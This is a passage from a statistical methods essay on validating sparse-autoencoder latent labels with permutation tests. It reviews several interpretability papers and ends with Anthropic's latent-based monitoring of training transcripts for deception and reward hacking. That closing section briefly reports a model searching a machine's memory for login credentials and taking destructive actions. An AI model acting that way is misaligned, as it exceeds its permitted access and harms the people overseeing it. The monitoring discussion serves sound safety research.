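Ince and colleagues stress that the formula works only if every possible combination occurs many times. Here there are 900 possible combinations and 10,000 tokens, and a sparse latent is inactive on most tokens. Most combinations with an active latent will occur rarely or never, so the formula overstates the bias. The average score over shuffled labels estimates the bias without assuming that every combination occurs many times.

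### The best of 16,384 latents

The search causes a much larger error. The correlation between an unrelated latent's state and the concept has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032. By chance, about one in 16,384 unrelated latents will have a correlation more than four standard errors from zero, so the best one will have a correlation of about 0.13.

For small correlations, mutual information is roughly $r^2/(2\ln 2)$, so a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to about 0.0116 bits, 16 times the bias. A latent that is active on half the texts would have this correlation if it were active on 56% of the legal texts and 44% of the others. With only 100 texts, the largest correlation expected by chance would be about 0.40, which corresponds to 70% of the legal texts and 30% of the others.

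In about 5% of such searches, the highest-scoring unrelated latent will exceed 0.15, so a latent has to score above roughly that value to be distinguished from chance. The calculation treats the latents as independent. If many of them respond to the same texts, the search is effectively smaller and the threshold is too strict. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for latents that are rarely active.

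### Latents that are rarely active

Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 texts are legal and that each latent was active on just three texts. The probability that all three are legal is

$$\frac{100\times 99\times 98}{1000\times 999\times 998}\approx 0.00097$$

so about 16 of the 16,384 latents will look perfectly selective by chance. Quiet place cells have the same problem.

Each of these latents has an enrichment of 10 and a correlation of 0.16, slightly above the threshold from the previous calculation. The normal approximation puts that correlation more than five standard errors from zero and gives a p-value of about two in ten million. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements as in the formula above, gives the correct p-value of about one in a thousand. To pass this test after a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 latents, a latent must be active on at least six texts,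 even if all of them are legal.

Fisher's test still assumes independent texts. Suppose the 1,000 texts are passages from longer documents, a tenth of which are legal, and each latent's three active passages come from one document, perhaps because they repeat a person's name. The probability that all three are legal is then 10%, and about 1,640 latents will look perfect.

### Tokens from the same document

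Dependence also affects latents that are often active. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 tokens, 100 from each of ten documents, and each document is either legal or not. Let the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of a latent's variance that lies between documents, be 0.1. With $m$ tokens per document, $n$ tokens are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{1000}{1+99\times 0.1}\approx 92$$

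independent ones. The best chance correlation among 16,384 latents rises from 0.13 to about 0.42.

This formula underestimates the effective sample size for a concept that changes within a document. If the concept's intraclass correlation is also 0.1, the product of the two correlations, 0.01, replaces $\rho$, and the tokens are equivalent to about 500 independent ones. For a concept that is fixed within each document, 92 is too high, because the researcher has only ten labels to compare and the normal approximation is unreliable with so few.

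The exact alternative is to reassign the labels among whole documents. If five of the ten documents are legal, there are 252 ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value for a test that counts both positive and negative correlations is 2/252, or 0.008. That is low enough for one latent chosen in advance, but a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 latents would require at least 22 documents.

### A usable procedure

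A single permutation test can cover the bias, the search and the dependence together:

1. Split the collection by document, keeping near-duplicates on the same side. Use one part to search for latents and the other to test them.
2. Score every latent on the search documents, leaving out those that were active in very few documents.
3. Reassign the concept labels among whole documents, leave the activations alone, recompute every latent's score and record the largest. Repeat this 999 times.
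4. Accept a latent if at most 49 of the 999 recorded maxima are as large as its real score.
5. Compare the accepted latents with controls that match their activity and the tokens they respond to.
6. Report the size of the effect on the test documents, with a null value subtracted.

Recording the maximum accounts for the search in the null distribution, as comparing best layers does for probes. Each shuffle applies to all the latents at once, which preserves their correlations and keeps the threshold from being stricter than necessary. This method also takes much less computation than a Bonferroni correction over 16,384 permutation tests, which requires at least 327,679 shuffles.

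The scores must be comparable between latents. With raw enrichment, the least active latents would produce the largest values in nearly every shuffle, so a more active latent with a real relation could never pass. Dividing each latent's score by its standard deviation over the shuffles removes most of this problem, and the minimum activity in step 2 removes most of the rest.

If the concept changes within a document, the document has no single label to reassign. The researcher can instead pair the activations from one document with the sequence of labels from another of similar length, just as session permutation pairs neural activity from one session with behaviour from another.

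The maximum test is valid on the documents used for the search, so the test documents are mainly needed for an unbiased estimate of the correlation. With 1,000 independent texts, a latent whose true correlation is 0.13 passes about 29% of the time, and when it passes, its measured correlation averages 0.17. On new documents, the average is 0.13.

Splitting the data reduces sensitivity somewhat. If a latent's true correlation is 0.2, the maximum test on all 1,000 texts detects it about 95% of the time. Taking the top ten latents from 500 texts and testing them on the other 500 with a Bonferroni correction detects it just over 80% of the time. Researchers with little text might reasonably use all of it for the maximum test and collect new texts later for the estimate.

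### Controls for words and for training

A latent that passes may still respond only to the word "plaintiff". To check, the researcher can calculate the latent's average activation for each token in the search documents, subtract these averages from its activations on the same tokens in the test documents, and test what remains. If nothing remains, the evidence supports the explanation that the latent detects a word. If "plaintiff" never occurs outside legal texts, the researcher cannot use these documents to tell whether the latent responds to the word or to legal text in general, and has to write texts that separate the two.

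Another approach is to shuffle only among matched items. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how different networks represent the same words, and shuffles labels only among words of equal length. Word length therefore cannot explain a match that beats the shuffles. The real match beat all 1,000 shuffles in every comparison, including those with an untrained network, so beating a matched shuffle does not show that training created the relation.

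*PhysSAE* (2026) uses a stricter null for that question. It studies networks trained to solve physics equations, whose activations vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept across points destroys its smoothness, which makes the test too easy to pass. Every concept in the study passed it by more than five standard deviations. Shuffling single tokens in text has the same flaw.

The study instead compares each trained network with five untrained networks and with 15 or 18 networks trained on other equations. Each of these null networks gets its own autoencoder and the same analysis. The networks trained on other equations are useful because they show which scores come from learning to solve equations in general. A trained network's score has to exceed the 95th percentile of the null scores. With 20 null networks, an unrelated network would do so about 5 to 10% of the time, depending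 on how the researchers calculate the percentile, so a study of many concepts needs a further correction.

### The size of the effect

The last step can follow the example of Meshulam and colleagues, who predicted a task variable from a brain region's activity, subtracted the score from suitable null data, and reported the remainder. One of their other analyses had no convenient null, so they reported its effect sizes without claiming significance.

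Subtracting a null value is a rough correction. It can remove too much from a sharply tuned unit, as it does for place cells, and it doesn't correct for selection if the unit was chosen using the same data. Enkhbayar reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the accepted and rejected sentiment latents and calls this a large and meaningful separation, but measures it on the same statistic used to accept or reject them. Comparing the top quarter of pure normal noise with the rest gives a d of about 2.5.

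### Tools that join information and resampling

The interactive tool in *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) comes closest to offering this procedure ready-made. It calculates the mutual information between each neuron and each concept, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. It also calculates each concept's share of the neuron's total information, summed over all the concepts in the study. A neuron qualifies if both values are higher than expected by chance.

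To build the null distribution, the tool shuffles the samples in the same way for every concept, which preserves the relationships between concepts. It then uses the maximum statistic for each measure and combines the two measures with a Bonferroni correction.

Knauer and colleagues applied it to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, using records of emergency-department visits. The concepts were 660 diagnostic codes at three levels of detail. The model had 192 neurons in each of 24 layers, or 4,608 in total, which made about three million pairs of neuron and concept. Fewer than 1% of the neurons, at most about 46, had a significant pair.

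They shuffled individual visits, although some patients had more than one. The original training data had 353,150 visits by 182,588 patients, fewer than two each on average, so the effect of repeat visits is probably modest. Shuffling whole patients, with each patient's visits kept together, would remove the doubt.

A more important limit is that shuffled labels cannot show whether TabPFN learned a concept or received it as input. One of the best pairs links a first-layer neuron to a code for fluid and electrolyte disorders, but the input table already had a column for such disorders. Knauer and colleagues observe that the neuron responds less to a related code for fluid loss, which they take as consistent with the model separating conditions that the column combines. Comparing TabPFN with copies that have random weights would show whether that separation requires training.

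The earlier *In Search of Grandmother Cells* uses formulas instead of shuffles. It ranks a neuron's mutual information among those of all the other neurons and assumes that, without a real preference, the scores are independent and have the same distribution, but neurons in one network are rarely independent. Because the ranking compares neurons with each other, a concept that every neuron tracked equally well would also produce no significant neurons. ConceptTracer's shuffles avoid both problems.

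*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses a maximum test without mutual information for sparse autoencoders. The paper studies why small chat models answer open-ended questions about themselves in a narrow vocabulary. For Qwen3-1.7B, it compares 1,633 answers to such questions with 1,994 answers about topics such as recipes and car engines.

They regrouped the answers at random 200 times, each time recording the largest difference in average activation between groups across about 32,000 latents. The answers came from only 40 prompts, so shuffling individual answers made the null distribution too narrow. In the worst case, where all the answers to a prompt are identical, the recorded differences would be about 9.5 times too small. Keeping each prompt's answers together when shuffling would avoid this.

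The test also reveals little about the vocabulary, because answers about feelings and answers about tomato soup differ in almost every way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had a closer comparison, because 367 answers to the introspective prompts did not use the vocabulary. They used these answers to rank the latents but not in the permutation test.

### The argument that text is cheap

Running another million texts through a language model is easy, and the additional data reduces sampling error. An interpretability researcher might therefore argue that these problems matter for rats and brain scans, where each observation is hard to collect, but not for language models. The table shows how large the strongest correlation produced by chance would be.

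| Independent texts | Standard error of one correlation | Best of 16,384 latents | Best of 16.8 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The reply is largely right for common concepts. With a million independent texts, limited-sampling bias and inflation from selection are both negligible, even for a huge dictionary. A researcher with that much text has little reason to report scores from only a few hundred examples.

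However, the texts must be independent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and a concept that is fixed within each document, ten documents never provide more information than 100 independent tokens, however long they are. A million texts are easy to collect, but deciding which ones contain deception takes careful judgement. If a language model supplies the labels, its systematic mistakes remain at any sample size, and a latent can score highly by tracking them. Rare concepts also require very large samples. If one document in 100,000 contains the concept, a million documents provide only about ten examples.

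More text also leaves confounds in place and can make their small effects statistically significant. In a million texts, a latent could pass only because legal texts are slightly longer. The reasoning latents that responded to stock phrases would have passed with any amount of similar text. More text from one corpus cannot show whether a label holds in another, and a random network's scores do not fall to chance as the sample grows. These errors require different comparisons, so a researcher with unlimited text should put more effort into steps 5 and 6 and less into the p-value.

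### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic uses latents to examine its models before release. In an earlier 2026 system card, it described sparse autoencoder features as one of several interpretability methods it had "experimented with". By April 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview described using such latents to monitor training transcripts on a large scale.

The team listed concepts, including deception, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and distress. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, which the team used to find the matching latents. The team then flagged any transcript in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning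 groups.

The calibration set provides a null distribution for the latent's activation on the transcript. It shows that the activation is unusually high for that latent, but it doesn't test the label because it doesn't show what the latent tracks. Contrasting pairs are a good start on testing the label if the two texts in each pair differ in little besides the concept. The card's description of the method includes no controls, such as shuffled labels, matched latents or random networks, to show how well the best latent in the dictionary would separate the pairs by chance.

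That may be good enough for monitoring. A false alarm means someone spends time reading a transcript, but they can tell from it whether the model did something wrong. False alarms could still be common. If the team used 20 unrelated latents, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Long transcripts would trigger more false alarms because each latent has more chances to exceed its threshold.

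A latent's label matters more when the card uses the latent as evidence of what the model represented. In one episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while latents for security risks and unsafe code were active. The card takes this as a sign that the model represented the actions as sensitive. That is plausible, but the same latents might be active whenever those commands occur, including in legitimate debugging. The right control would be the latents' activations in harmless sessions with the same commands.

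Elsewhere the card uses a control of this kind. It compares the steps before a destructive action with the steps before a harmless decision to stop and think, in otherwise similar transcripts. It correctly computes confidence intervals across scenarios, since tokens from one scenario are not independent. The comparison covers directions for emotions and personality traits, which the team also tested by steering (adding them to the model's activations).

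Steering results also need careful interpretation. Strengthening the latent for unsafe code made the model search for credentials less, often because it refused the task. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar effect with a latent labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. The model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of samples normally and in none when they amplified the latent strongly. Testing only one steering strength can therefore mislead readers about what a latent does. They also compared steering along three latents together with steering along random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. Meaningless placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 samples with the latents and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions, so the damage depended on the directions and not just on the size of the change.

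The emotion directions come from a method that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. Using the same topics for every emotion keeps the topic from being confused with the emotion. For each emotion, the team averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

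To check the labels, the researchers looked at which passages in a separate set of documents activated each direction most. They also changed a single number in otherwise fixed prompts, such as the dose of a painkiller someone had taken, and found that the activations changed with the level of danger, not just the wording. This is a strong control for token identity, though it covers only a few situations. The researchers acknowledge that their directions probably still reflect some confounds in the stories.

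One of their results shows how the maximum statistic could help. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and correlated its preferences with the activation of each emotion direction. "Blissful" had a correlation of 0.71 and "hostile" −0.74. If the 64 activities were independent, the strongest correlation among 171 unrelated directions would be about 0.34. But the activities came from eight categories, such as "helpful" and "unsafe". If the category alone determined both the preference and the activation, there would be eight independent observations, and the strongest chance correlation would be about 0.86. The actual chance maximum lies somewhere between these two values, and permuting whole categories would help to estimate it.

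The steering experiment is better evidence. The team added a direction to the model's activations for half of the activities and left the rest unchanged. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the model's preference for the steered activities, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it. Across 35 directions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation. We would not expect this if the original correlation came from a coincidence between categories and activations.

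Anthropic's researchers are also looking for better units. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, calls many latents "boring" because they track syntax or particular tokens, and describes an autoencoder trained on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. Averaging also leaves one observation per turn instead of hundreds of dependent tokens. Turns in the same conversation are still related, so a permutation test should permute whole conversations.
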